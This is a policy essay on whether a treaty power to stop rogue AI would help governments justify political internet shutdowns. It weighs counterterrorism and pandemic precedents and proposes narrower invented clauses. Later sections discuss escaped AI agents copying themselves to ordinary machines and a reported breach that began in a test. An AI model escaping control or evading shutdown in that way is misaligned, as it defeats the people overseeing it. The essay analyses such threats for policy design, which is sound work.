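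Even in the democracies, lawmakers and researchers are keener on the power to disconnect than governments are. Britain's government rejected a last-resort power over data centres. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Few governments, democratic or not, seem to want an international body that could order them to switch something off.

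Some democracies also oppose shutdowns. Access Now reports that the Freedom Online Coalition, which had 41 members in 2025, published a statement that year against treating shutdowns as normal in armed conflict. Britain is a member. The United States helped found the coalition but announced in January 2026 that it would leave, so it has become a less reliable opponent of shutdowns than its own record suggests.

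The states that use internet shutdowns most have not asked for these powers because they can already cut access under their own laws, and a treaty might require them to notify other states, publish evidence or restore service by a certain date. A new power would be more useful to a government whose courts sometimes stop it from cutting access, such as India's, or to one that cares a lot about its reputation abroad.

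The absence of public demands is only moderate evidence, though. Governments often negotiate in private, and the July breach left them little time to develop new positions before the end of 2026. They can also benefit from a clause they didn't propose. If democracies proposed a treaty on rogue AI, Russia or China could accept the idea and then ask for wording that let each state decide what counted as an emergency on its own networks. Russia's decree shows how broad that definition could be.

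## Would an international rogue-AI clause make political shutdowns easier?

An international rogue-AI clause would probably make political shutdowns easier in some countries if it mentioned communications and let each government decide when to use it. Governments that already cut the internet whenever they like would gain little from the clause, but it would matter more to those that need a judge, a phone company or a foreign partner to go along with a shutdown.

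No known treaty draft contains such a clause, so the best evidence comes from earlier emergencies and international rules that gave governments new powers.

### How a clause could help

An international rogue-AI clause could give officials legal cover, lead governments to buy equipment and hold drills that make shutdowns faster, or give diplomats a defence against criticism. Each of these would work only under certain conditions.

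A rogue-AI clause would provide useful legal cover at home only where a judge might otherwise stop the shutdown. In some countries, a treaty becomes part of national law when the government ratifies it, and officials could cite it in court at once. In others, including Britain and India, parliament has to pass a law first. Members of parliament may ask fewer questions about a bill if they think their country has already promised to pass it. The resulting law could provide the legal basis for a shutdown that Togo lacked when it lost its case in the ECOWAS court.

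Whether the clause could justify a shutdown under international law depends on the kind of document that contains it. An ordinary treaty would not release a government from its duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A binding UN Security Council resolution might, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts members' duties under the Charter above their duties under other treaties.

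British forces held a man in Iraq for more than three years without charge, and in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011) Britain argued that a UN Security Council resolution authorising "all necessary measures" required the detention. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It presumed that the Council does not mean to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly, and it found "all necessary measures" too vague. A rogue-AI clause that also named the suspension of communications would be harder for judges to interpret so narrowly.

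A government might also claim a duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse waiting. The paper is about regulating AI development, but a minister could use its argument to claim that she had to cut the networks before she could prove there was a danger.

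The equipment argument holds only if the clause makes a government add a capability it lacks to public networks. A duty to be able to suspend communications would make it easier to switch off phones, especially in a country with many operators and no central control, but a duty to be able to halt data centres would not. Drills would settle in advance who calls whom and which engineer carries out the order. Staff who had practised a shutdown would also be less likely to question one.

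Better equipment could also make shutdowns narrower, because an operator that can isolate one building does not need to disconnect a province. But that depends on what officials want to do with it. Russia justified its 2019 law as protection against foreigners who might disconnect the country, and its regulator now blocks YouTube with the filters the law required.

A diplomatic defence helps a government only if criticism can hurt it, for example through lost aid or a cancelled summit, and if other governments hesitate to reject the official reason. They might hesitate because they cannot tell whether the AI threat is real, or because they want to keep the same option for themselves. Terrorism laws offer a precedent. *Constructing a Global Counterterrorist Legislation Database* notes that calling a law "counterterrorist" brought governments legitimacy at home and abroad.

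### An invented case: a province before an election

The country and the treaty in this example are invented. The treaty requires each state to take "all necessary measures, including suspension of communications" against an uncontrolled AI. It does not define an uncontrolled AI or say who must confirm that one exists.

Suppose a country votes on Sunday, and on Thursday evening its communications minister announces that AI agents have taken over servers at a university in the northern province. Four million people live there, and the opposition usually wins. Nobody outside the ministry knows whether the agents exist. The minister cites the treaty and orders operators to cut mobile and home internet across the province until Tuesday, but the university's own fibre line to the capital stays up.

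| Critic | What they could say without the clause | What changes with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition lawyer | The telecoms law mentions only "public order", which is too vague for this | The government has a specific legal basis, so she has to argue that the cut was not "necessary" |
| Phone company | It needs a written order and a legal basis before it acts | It has both, and its engineers practised the procedure in the spring |
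| Election observers | The cut comes three days before a vote, and officials have given no convincing reason | The timing still looks bad, but there is now a specific reason that they cannot check |
| Foreign government | The shutdown is unjustified and should end | It has to explain why it doubts the threat, and it has signed the same treaty |

The critics would still have good arguments. They could say that isolating the university would have been enough, and that leaving it connected made no sense if the agents were there. Outside measurements might show that its line was working. The human rights covenant would still require the least intrusive measure, so the lawyer would not have to prove that the minister was lying.

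A minister who shuts down the internet a few days before an election needs a legal defence that lasts only until the vote. If a judge gives her ministry five days to produce computer logs as evidence, the election will be over before the court sees them. A rogue-AI clause could therefore help a government keep the internet off through the vote even if every court eventually ruled against it. The clause would make the most difference where judges can act within days, because where cases take years, the minister could already count on the delay. The Togo case took nearly three years.

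Citing the clause would also carry some risk for the minister. Other countries might offer to send experts, and an AI company might deny that any of its models had escaped. Fewer people could contradict a claim about public order, so a cautious minister might well keep using that excuse.

### What happened after Resolution 1373

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required every UN member to make terrorism a serious crime but did not define terrorism, so governments could choose their own definitions. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law* that Brunei's definition covered anyone who "counsels disobedience to the law", and that other states took old laws against subversion or communism and replaced those words with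 "terrorism".

Scheppele argues that many states took the Council's resolutions as "legal permission (or cover)" for things they might not otherwise have done. One of her examples is a 2004 New Zealand law that required phone and internet companies to be able to intercept communications. A Council resolution may have helped the bill pass, but the United States had required something similar since 1994, so New Zealand might have passed it anyway.

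She also cites an Associated Press count for the ten years after the 2001 attacks, when authorities in 66 countries arrested 119,000 people for terrorism offences and convicted slightly more than 35,000. More than half the convictions were in Turkey and China, mostly in conflicts with Kurds and Uighurs that had little to do with the attacks. These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence of what the resolution caused. Turkey had been fighting Kurdish separatists since the 1980s and had passed its main anti-terrorism law in 1991, so it would probably have convicted many of the same people without the resolution.

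Blaming the resolution for repression requires showing that it led governments to pass new laws and that those laws made repression worse. There is reasonable evidence that it led to new laws. According to *The 9/11 Effect*, the Council gave states 90 days to report on their progress, and many treated this as a deadline for new legislation. Pokalova (2015), in *Legislative Responses to Terrorism*, found that before the 9/11 attacks, states' decisions to pass terrorism laws correlated with the number of terrorist groups on their territory. Afterwards, the best predictors were whether a state already had such laws and whether it had joined the American-led War on Terror.

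Pokalova's result suggests that governments were responding to each other more than to danger at home. It can't isolate the resolution's effect, though, because the resolution applied to every UN member from the same day, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The United States was also pressing its allies for new laws at the same time.

The evidence that the terrorism laws increased repression is mixed. In *Does counterterrorist legislation hurt human rights practices?*, Shor, Filkobski and colleagues (2016) examined core rights, such as protection from torture and killings by the state, between 1981 and 2009. In most countries, they found little sign that terrorism laws made abuses worse, but more repression followed in countries with a middling human rights record.

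A second study looked at freedoms more relevant to shutdowns. In *Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties*, Shor, Baccini and colleagues (2017) scored 142 countries on how much they restricted expression, assembly, religion and movement between 1976 and 2009. They checked whether restrictions were tighter in the year after a new terrorism law, controlling for terrorist attacks, unrest, wars, wealth and democracy, which might affect both the laws and the restrictions.

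When they treated all countries alike, only freedom of expression got significantly worse. When they separated countries by their level of repression, a pattern appeared:

- In the least repressive countries, including most of northern and western Europe, a new law had no significant effect.
- In countries with low to middling repression, a new law raised the odds of moving to the next, harsher score by between 58 and 126 per cent.
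- In the most repressive countries, including Russia, China and Iran, new laws did not make things worse and may even have been followed by slightly less repression, although most of those results were not significant.

This increase in odds means that a government with a 10 per cent chance of moving to the harsher score would have a 15 to 20 per cent chance with a new law. That is a real effect if the law caused it, but most governments would still not move.

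The study can't fully settle whether the laws were the cause. A government already planning a crackdown might pass a terrorism law first, in which case the law would be a result of that plan. The study also measures only whether a state passed at least one terrorism law in a given year, so a narrow law on bank transfers counts the same as a sweeping one on dissent.

Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if legal cover mattered. In the freest countries, courts and the press can stop officials from abusing a new law, while the harshest governments do not need a new law. The middle group contains most of the world's countries, and by Shor and colleagues' scores it includes Britain, Greece and Israel.

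The Global Observatory points out that governments have commissioned very few studies of whether their terrorism laws work. It also notes that Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, did not directly blame those laws for the decline in freedom it recorded.

### Emergency powers in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic gave almost every government a real reason to keep people at home, which also kept them from protesting. Research by Tiril Rahn and four colleagues, described in Oxford DPIR's *Repressive governments restricted citizens’ freedoms for longer*, found that repressive governments imposed lockdowns earlier and kept them longer than more liberal ones. Rahn's team argues that foreigners found it hard to object because a lockdown for health reasons looks much like one meant to stop dissent.

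However, the timing of a lockdown could be misleading on its own. A repressive government might lock down early because its hospitals are weak or because its police can easily enforce a lockdown. The motive was similarly unclear in Tunisia, where the government banned gatherings two days before a planned opposition demonstration (World Politics Review's *The Pandemic Is Providing Cover for ‘Opportunistic Repression’*). The date was suspicious, but the ban could also have been meant to keep the virus from spreading at the demonstration.

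*Opportunistic Repression* (Grasse, Pavlik and colleagues, 2021) is the study that comes closest to showing cause. It found that violence by African states against civilians rose when governments imposed lockdowns. It then compared areas within Uganda, which all faced the same virus and had the same national government, and found that the increase was concentrated in areas that had given President Museveni less support in the 2016 election.

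Health alone is a poor explanation for that pattern, because a virus does not infect people according to how they voted. Crowding might explain some of it, because the capital, Kampala, had voted against Museveni and busy streets are harder to clear. Grasse and colleagues also considered whether the government was responding to unrest or trying to prevent it, and concluded that opportunism fitted the Ugandan evidence better.

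The pattern is older than COVID-19. *Government Targeting of Refugees in the Midst of Epidemics* used data from 1996 to 2015 and found that outbreaks made government repression of refugees more likely and more extensive, especially in less democratic countries.

These studies give fairly good evidence that governments exploit real emergencies, but much weaker evidence about an international clause, because no treaty ordered anyone to lock down. The World Health Organization declared an emergency, but governments imposed the restrictions under their own laws. The international health rules in force at the time required states to avoid measures more intrusive than the reasonable alternatives. Museveni's security forces used the emergency against his opponents without needing an international rule.

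### False-news laws

Governments also used the pandemic to justify new laws against false information. The International Press Institute, a press-freedom group, counted at least 17 countries that passed such laws or decrees in about eight months. CIMA, an American centre that supports independent media, counts 78 countries with laws against false or misleading information since 2011 and says the largest increase came during the pandemic.

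Many of these laws were loosely worded. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation studied 32 laws and proposals from 2020 to 2023. Nieman Lab reports that 13 of them were connected to COVID-19, few protected factual reporting, and the maximum penalty in Zimbabwe was 20 years in prison. Such a law could easily stay in force after the emergency that led parliament to pass it.

It is less clear that the laws put more journalists in prison. CNTI (2024) cites a count of 363 reporters jailed worldwide in 2022, of whom 39 (11 per cent) were held under false-news or disinformation rules. Some of the 39 would probably have been jailed on other charges without those rules. An Associated Press report from August 2020, carried by OPB (2020), found at least nine cases in Russia against ordinary people accused of spreading "untrue information", but said that incomplete figures made it hard to tell whether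 crackdowns on the press were increasing.

The false-news laws are therefore good evidence that an emergency helps governments pass vague laws, but we can't learn much from them about how much those laws change afterwards.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

Of the three precedents, the UN Convention against Cybercrime looks most like a possible rogue-AI treaty. Russia proposed it in 2019, the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and governments began signing it in October 2025. It requires states to outlaw acts such as hacking and to authorize their police to collect electronic evidence, but none of the police powers it requires is for cutting off a network.

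Human rights groups opposed the UN Cybercrime Convention partly because it lets states ask each other for electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country sets its own sentences, so spreading false news would qualify in a country where it carries a maximum of 20 years. The state receiving the request could still refuse to help in a political case.

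The convention is too new for anyone to have studied whether it increases repression, but its history shows how much the wording can change in negotiations. The final text says that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to remove that sentence, but a large majority voted to keep it. The text also requires communications companies to help collect data only within their existing technical capability, so it does not oblige them to install new surveillance equipment. A rogue-AI treaty could include both protections, but the broad clause in the example has neither.

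### "They can do it anyway"

Many governments do not need a new excuse to shut down the internet. Russia's FSB no longer has to cite any threat. Myanmar's military does not publish its orders, so it would have little use for a rogue-AI clause to justify them. No government is known to have blamed a rogue AI for a shutdown.

The research on terrorism laws supports this reply for the harshest governments. Myanmar, Russia and Iran together had 125 of the shutdowns recorded in 2025, or 40 per cent, and an AI clause would probably have changed very few of those. Anyone predicting that a treaty would greatly increase the world total would need to explain where the extra shutdowns would come from.

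A clause could still do harm in some countries. Courts in Sudan, Zimbabwe and Zambia have acted against shutdowns. Governments also make concessions without losing in court. A government might shut down the internet for five days when it wanted ten, or spare the capital because embassies would complain. A better excuse could make shutdowns longer or wider without increasing their number.

### Could a shared rule restrain governments?

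A treaty could make political shutdowns easier to challenge. The ITU constitution already lets a state suspend its international service without giving a reason. A treaty could define a rogue AI, require evidence, and oblige states to isolate data centres before interfering with public networks. Critics could then compare an order with an agreed standard instead of arguing, as they often must now, about what "public order" means.

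Resolution 1373 is good evidence for this view. Much of the trouble came from the Council's failure to define terrorism, which left nearly 200 governments to write their own definitions. If a frightening AI incident happened with no treaty in place, governments might likewise each pass their own broad law. A precise agreement reached beforehand could be safer.

But rules restrain governments only if somebody can check what they do and penalize violations. According to Miaan Group, Iran has ignored even the ITU requirement to give notice of a suspension. States have also long adopted laws mainly to satisfy other states. Shor and colleagues describe some terrorism laws as window dressing that had few consequences in practice. A government could likewise treat a duty to publish evidence as window dressing and still make full use of the power to suspend communications.

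A treaty on AI would also leave governments free to justify shutdowns on existing grounds. If an order failed the treaty's test for a rogue AI, the minister could withdraw it and issue another on grounds of public order. To reduce political shutdowns, the treaty would have to limit those existing grounds too, which Russia, China and Iran would almost certainly refuse. The example clause would restrain governments very little, since its only limit is the word "necessary" and the government decides what that means. A more narrowly drafted clause could restrain them more.

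### Would collective enforcement prevent abuse?

Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch" that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI worldwide. They take the risk of authoritarianism seriously and want an early multilateral treaty that places the same obligations on every member and that members enforce together. They think this system would carry "relatively little risk of authoritarian control" because no single government could impose it on the others.

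They also compare the switch with the alternatives. They fear that one country, probably the United States, will build superhuman AI first and use it to force a halt on everyone else, leaving that country with enormous power and nobody to check it. If governments leave AI companies alone, a company or a state might still use the technology to take control. Anyone who accepts that superhuman AI is close has to compare the switch with those dangers and can't treat doing nothing as safe.

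The Off Switch plan also mostly targets chips and data centres. A government that switched off a data centre under an international agreement would not disconnect voters in a distant province, unless the data centre also ran services they needed. On this point, the plan is much less dangerous than the example clause.

However, the risk they compare is "lock-in", meaning that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. A five-day internet shutdown in one province falls far short of that. A system could carry little risk of global dictatorship and still give dozens of ordinary governments a useful excuse for shutdowns.

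Barnett and Scher are also more cautious in their detailed comparison. They rate the risk of lock-in as "Mid" for the Off Switch, the same as for leaving companies mostly alone, and "High" for an American national project. They accept that a coordinated switch could be abused for authoritarian ends, but think careful design could reduce the danger. They do not settle how to protect the switch from a power grab, so their optimism depends partly on safeguards that nobody has designed yet.

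The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously, but national governments carried it out, and the abuses happened at that stage. Collective enforcement would therefore protect people in the example province only if an outside body had to approve each suspension of communications, or could at least end one quickly. A slow committee might be useless against a fast-spreading AI, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto action against itself.

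Collective control would probably work better for data centres. There are fewer of them, inspectors can visit them, and wrongly switching one off would usually harm the public less than disconnecting a province.

### Where a clause would matter most

The effect would be largest in countries where the government wants to cut access and somebody can still get in its way.

India is probably the most important case. Its officials order dozens of shutdowns a year but have to justify them under the Supreme Court's rules. They can already suspend service in a public emergency, so an AI clause would add no basic power. But it would give them a more impressive reason for a shutdown, and judges would find the evidence harder to question than a police report about a local riot. India also has no national filter. If a treaty led it to build a central system for cutting networks, that system might do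 more to make shutdowns easier than the new legal justification would.

West African governments subject to the ECOWAS court are in a similar position, since Togo and Nigeria have both lost cases there. A treaty could allow a government to overcome the objection that defeated Togo, but the court would still have to consider whether the shutdown was necessary.

Phone companies matter most where they are privately owned, particularly by a foreign group that answers to shareholders and regulators at home. Such a company might delay, or at least publish, an order that has no clear legal basis. It would have much less reason to delay an order that cited a treaty its home country had signed. In Iran, a state company controls the main international connections, so the government does not have to persuade a private company to cut them.

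An international rogue-AI clause would help governments that want to keep both their allies' goodwill and the option of a shutdown. Kenya belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, which campaigns against shutdowns, yet Access Now listed three shutdowns there in 2025. Such a government would find it easier to justify a shutdown to its allies by citing an AI emergency than by citing an exam or a protest. Russia would gain less from the clause because it had already lost most of that goodwill by 2022.

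In countries with the strongest protections, a clause would probably have little immediate effect on how officials behave. The main worry there is the equipment. A careful government could build a central cut-off for AI emergencies, test it every year and never misuse it, but if that government lost an election, its successor could inherit the cut-off and misuse it.

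## Can the power be written so that it cannot be used for censorship?

Careful drafting could stop a government from using a rogue-AI power to justify an internet shutdown, but the government could still order one if another law already allows it. The most useful limit is probably a clause stating that the power does not extend to the public's internet access, because outsiders can check whether people are still online but can rarely check whether a rogue AI exists.

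Current proposals are vague about limits. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Also in October 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, proposed rules for American state governors. Legislatures wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict people's movements and take private property.

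Cato wants legislatures to narrow these powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose AI was involved. Public anxiety or a company's unchecked internal warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones.

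These are sensible rules for an American state, but most internet shutdowns end within a day, long before the 14-day limit would require a legislature to vote. A vote is also a weak check where the ruling party controls parliament. Still, Cato is right about setting limits early. Michigan's supreme court and Pennsylvania's voters limited their governors' emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic only after the governors had used them.

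### Five limits and how officials could evade them

The simplest limit is to let officials shut down only AI models and the data centres and chips that run them, not phone masts, home connections or undersea cables. But a data centre may also host news sites and messaging services, so a minister who closed one because of an AI could silence a newspaper that rents space there. The law would have to require officials to isolate only the machines running the AI.

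Even a power limited to AI services can restrict what people read and write. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*, Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Kevin Chen argue that losing access to AI may come to resemble losing electricity or the internet. They think people who lose access should get an explanation and some recourse.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) stays at the model layer but could still affect individuals. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend users who pose a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out suspending a journalist over something unrelated. But asking the Secretary to reconsider would not pause the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for the order.

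A treaty should state that it gives no power to cut, slow or filter the public's internet access, or to restrict lawful content. Leaving public networks out of the text may not protect them. A 2009 US cybersecurity bill originally gave the president an internet "kill switch" for emergencies. Its sponsors redrafted it after protests, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, still found it unclear whether the president could limit internet traffic, according to eWeek's *Presidential Internet Kill Switch May Still Be Alive*.

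Officials could try to evade that exclusion by calling a cut something else, such as the traffic rerouting that Russia's decree allows. The exclusion should therefore depend on how a measure affects the public, whatever officials call it. "Lawful content" is also a weak phrase, because a government can outlaw content, as many did with false-news laws during the pandemic. It would be safer to refer to expression that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects.

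A treaty could also say that it authorises no act that would otherwise be unlawful. A government could not then cite the treaty as the legal basis for a shutdown if it had no other, as Togo did not in the ECOWAS court. The treaty could not empower anyone to close a data centre either, so each country would have to pass its own law for that. But a government can make shutdowns lawful at home with a broad statute, as India and Russia have. The covenant would still apply to both countries, though this clause would not help enforce it.

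Somebody also has to decide whether there is a rogue AI. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that would be the Secretary, after consulting two other senior officials of the same government. The bill lists four kinds of incident, and only one requires serious harm, meaning at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Many ordinary malfunctions might fit that description. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the July breach, which began in a test, did not count.

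Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the measure "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He does not mean censorship in particular. One of his worries is that companies would meet the government's safety standard and then stop improving.

A technical panel independent of both the government and the company would be a better judge than a minister. Cato asks for independence from the company but not from the government, so a governor could fill the body with loyal officials. A government could also withhold the logs from an honest panel. Perez wants independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence behind a stop. Foreign members would also help, because a minister could not easily dismiss or threaten them.

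The panel's finding should not replace review by a court. Berin Szoka of the American think tank TechFreedom says in the group's *internet kill switch bill will return* that no tightening of an earlier kill-switch bill's definitions would prevent abuse "without meaningful judicial review".

Publishing the evidence would let other experts check the panel's work. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a government could use secrecy as an excuse to publish a vague summary and withhold any evidence that contradicts it.

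The ministry could also forge the logs. One partial remedy is to make it publish a cryptographic hash of them on the day of the order. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. If the ministry later gave the panel altered logs, their hash would not match the published one. This would not help if the logs were false from the start.

### A broad clause, redrafted

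The invented treaty discussed earlier required states to take "all necessary measures, including suspension of communications" against an uncontrolled AI. A narrower version, also invented, might read:

1. Each state shall pass a law that lets a named authority order a company to stop an AI system, or the data-centre equipment running it. The authority may do so only if the system is outside its operator's control and is causing, or about to cause, deaths or serious damage to essential services.
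2. The order shall stop no more than necessary, and the authority shall protect other users of the same data centre.
3. This article does not allow any measure that cuts, slows or filters the public's access to the internet, telephone service or a communications platform, or that restricts expression protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.
4. This article authorises no act that would otherwise be unlawful, and no state may cite it to justify a measure that paragraph 3 excludes.
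5. The authority shall first obtain a finding from a technical panel independent of the government and the company. In an urgent case it may act first, but the order lapses after 24 hours unless the panel confirms it.
6. The authority shall publish the order when it takes effect, and the finding within a day of receiving it. It may withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack if the panel and a court can see them.
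7. The order lapses after 14 days unless the legislature renews it on new evidence.

In the hypothetical case, the communications minister announces on the Thursday evening before a Sunday election that AI agents have taken over university servers. She wants to take a whole opposition province offline.

Under the narrow clause, the minister could have the affected servers switched off at once, but the panel would have to confirm the order by Friday evening. If it did, the servers would stay off and everyone's phones would keep working. But if the urgent period were 72 hours instead of 24, she could act without the panel until Sunday evening, when the voting was over.

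She could no longer use the treaty to defend cutting off the whole province. An opposition lawyer would not have to argue over whether the cut was necessary, because paragraph 3 prohibits it. A foreign government could object without disputing that the agents existed. The phone company would again be relying on a vague telecoms law, and its engineers would not have practised cutting off the public in treaty drills.

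The minister could still order the cut under that telecoms law and say it was for public order. She could also abuse the narrow power. Suppose the university's servers host a student newspaper and a site where volunteers post vote counts from each polling station. If she ordered the servers offline on Saturday evening, the 24 hours would cover all of election day. Paragraph 2 should protect those sites, but perhaps nobody would enforce it in time. A panel member on call during elections could reduce this risk by reviewing such orders within an hour or two.

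### What governments did after courts set limits

Written safeguards have had a mixed record in India. The Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin* in January 2020 that officials must publish their shutdown orders. Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation later found that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once from 2020 to 2022, and that 11 of those 18 had not published the orders. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2021 that the central government kept no records of the shutdowns that states imposed.

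The judgment did not quickly end the shutdown that had prompted it either. Fast mobile internet returned throughout Jammu and Kashmir only in February 2021, almost 13 months later. Officials elsewhere kept shutting down the internet for reasons that were hard to call emergencies. Rajasthan, for example, suspended mobile internet in many districts for a teachers' exam in September 2021.

Still, the ruling was useful, because lawyers can challenge the orders that some states do publish, and researchers can count them. The government also wrote the duty to publish into its 2024 suspension rules. India's recorded shutdowns have fallen, though unrest and exam timetables vary from year to year and could explain much of the change.

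West African governments have been even less consistent. Togo lost its case in the ECOWAS court in 2020, yet it restricted the internet again in 2025. Guinea lost a similar case in autumn 2023 over restrictions imposed in 2020, before the military took power. By late November the military government was restricting social media again, and the restrictions lasted about three months. Nigeria's case shows little about whether governments obey the court, because Nigeria lifted its Twitter ban in January 2022, six months before the court declared the ban unlawful.

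A government can lose in court, pay compensation and still impose another shutdown at the next crisis. Safeguards that depend on its cooperation afterwards, such as a duty to publish, are weaker than those that deny it the means to misuse the power, such as not building a central cut-off. Confining the treaty's equipment and drills to data centres may therefore protect people better than detailed procedural rules.

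The equipment can be dangerous even if the government does not misuse it. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the American bills would build remote kill switches into AI systems that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly depend on. A hacker who took control of such a switch could disrupt all of them. That is a reason to keep the switches few and well guarded, especially any that could disconnect a province from the internet.

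### What outsiders can measure

Independent measurements could show whether a government had kept to the exclusion in paragraph 3. Each main source would give different evidence about the invented province.

| Source | What it records | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Radar | The volume of internet traffic | A sudden fall in the province, and when traffic came back |
| IODA | Whether networks are reachable | Which operators went offline, and whether the university's own network stayed up |
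| OONI | Volunteers' tests of sites and apps | Whether a news site or messaging app was unreachable while others loaded |

If several competing operators lose traffic within minutes of each other, without a power cut or damage to a shared cable, an official order is the most likely explanation. A broken cable is a very unlikely cause if messaging apps fail but the rest of the internet works.

The measurements have gaps, however. OONI's volunteers cannot send in results during a total blackout because they need a working connection. Many phones share a small number of public internet addresses, which makes a mobile shutdown harder to detect from outside. These tools also cannot show who gave an order, why, or whether AI agents had taken over the university's servers.

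Nobody would need to know any of that to enforce an exclusion of public networks. Observers could say that the province went offline and that the treaty did not allow it, even if the threat was genuine.

### If the AI has already spread to ordinary machines

A power confined to data centres might fail in the emergency people fear most. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* accepts that disconnecting or closing a data centre works against most current AI, because companies host nearly all of it there. Stopping an AI on someone's own device is harder, because the authorities need remote access to the device and its owner may have disabled the control.

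Even data centres may be hard to stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), finds that no American official could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI. Officials would have to locate the AI, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would do it. A narrow clause with excellent safeguards would have the same fault if nobody had prepared the data centres for a shutdown.

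Companies can act faster than any panel. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could stop an agent before a government had heard of it, but they would be of little use once copies were running on machines OpenAI did not control.

Some network measures are much narrower than an internet shutdown. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain that a network-level stop can mean blocking one internet address or breaking the connections between many. They think an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require a combination of broader measures. They also want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident.

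Orders under a network power for this case should target specific machines, never a population or an area. An order might require operators to block 400 addresses from which copies of the AI are attacking a power company, or to disconnect the company's control systems from the internet. The panel would first have to find that copies were running outside data centres, and that stopping the model or its chips had failed or could not work in time. An on-call judge would also have to approve the order.

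The order should lapse after a day unless the government shows that the order is slowing the AI, for example because fewer new machines are being infected. Restrictions should then end in stages as the evidence improves. Perez finds that no binding instrument in his survey fully explains when a stopped system may restart, though the staged return of Anthropic's models offers a rough example.

Police have removed widespread malicious software without disconnecting the public. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a program that had infected more than a million computers. That April they used those servers to make the program uninstall itself. An AI that did not depend on central servers would be harder to remove. Officials could also abuse the power to delete software from people's computers, so it would need separate court approval.

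Identifying the right machines would be the hardest part. Many homes or websites can share one address, and an agent could move to another address. Filters that look for suspicious traffic also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of a city's million connections carry an AI's traffic, and a filter catches all 100 but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, which is close to the error rate telecom sources give for Russia's VPN filters. Blocking every flagged connection would cut off about 50,000 innocent customers, or roughly 500 for every real case. A power aimed at particular machines could therefore cause a small internet shutdown by accident.

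A minister could also deliberately add an opposition website to a list of 400 addresses and hope that nobody noticed. Publishing the list would make this riskier for her, because OONI's volunteers could test each site on it, but the AI could also read the list and learn which addresses to abandon. The panel could see the list first and publish it a day or two later, though in the last days of an election campaign even that delay might be long enough to serve the minister's purpose.

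If copies had spread to machines that nobody could identify, only a much broader cut might slow them. A treaty should probably still leave that power out. A government facing such a catastrophe could proclaim an emergency under the covenant and notify the ITU, as it can now, and it would have to defend the cut on its own evidence. Some governments might then hesitate or lack the equipment when hours mattered, and people who think such a catastrophe is likely may find that risk too high. But a national cut probably would not contain an AI, and governments already order hundreds of shutdowns a year for other purposes and would use this power for them too.
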